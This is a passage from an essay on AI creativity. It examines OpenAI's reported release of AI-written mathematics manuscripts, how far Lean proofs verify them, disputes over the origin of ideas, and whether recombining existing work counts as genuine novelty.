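On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each group corresponds to one solved problem, the success rate is about 9%. This rate is not comparable with Astra's 3%, because some results are only partial and OpenAI chose which ones to publish.

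About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A Lean proof shows that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but mathematicians still have to check that the statement matches the paper's claim and that the result is new and worth having.

The other results depend on human review, which has only begun. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Mint reports in *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. An independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

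People can dispute where an idea came from even when a proof is correct. In September 2026, OpenAI published a claimed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the motion of fluids. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, as Information Age reports in *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). OpenAI denies this. Lean could not settle where the ideas came from, because it checks only the steps of an argument.

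A model may succeed partly by searching through many possible proofs. Even if a single attempt rarely works, many attempts may produce at least one valid proof, which a checker such as Lean can identify. OpenAI said its model spent about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes solution. The average result in the October release used as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Reinforcement learning may also contribute. Rewards based on people's preferences made older models' wording more conventional. But when a program can check the answer, training can reward any valid proof, even one that hardly resembles human work. The published success rates do not show how much this training contributed compared with search or the original training text. OpenAI has not named the model or released its prompts, which makes this harder for outsiders to work out.

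### Whether recombination is enough

Lu and colleagues argue that skilled authors do more than recombine existing text. They compare language models to DJs, who mix existing tracks, and authors such as Hemingway to composers, because authors draw on their own experiences, emotions and opinions. The researchers' index gives this view only limited support, because it measures how much wording a text shares with other texts, not where its ideas came from. The writers in Saakyan and colleagues' study also found some quite familiar phrases creative.

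Mathematics provides the best case that generated work can be new. Adamczewski and Bloom describe solutions ranging from copies of published proofs to new applications and combinations of known techniques, and they say the latter can amount to legitimate research. GPT-5.4 Pro's reported solution of Erdős problem 1196 may be an example. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, Tao says it reveals a previously undescribed connection between the structure of whole numbers and Markov processes, which are random processes whose next step depends only on the current state. Kevin Barreto, a commentator who was about to join OpenAI, called the technique a creative step that mathematicians had overlooked. Both fields already existed, so this is combinational creativity in Boden's sense, and if Tao is right, the connection is also new to everyone.

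The two sides partly judge different things. A combination that proves an open conjecture is valuable wherever its parts came from, and the proof shows that the combination works. A story has no such test, and a reader may care whether it expresses someone's experience. Even in mathematics, a correct answer may not satisfy people who want to understand it. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of OpenAI's manuscripts AI slop, while Michael Douglas of Harvard said their publication began a new era.

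None of these tests measures transformative creativity. Nagarajan and colleagues leave it out of their tasks, and a benchmark of existing conjectures cannot measure whether a model asks better questions. Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model chose some of its own problems, because the problems were so specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, new questions within existing fields would be exploration. A concept that changed which questions mathematicians ask would be stronger evidence of transformation, but it would take time to see whether they adopted it.
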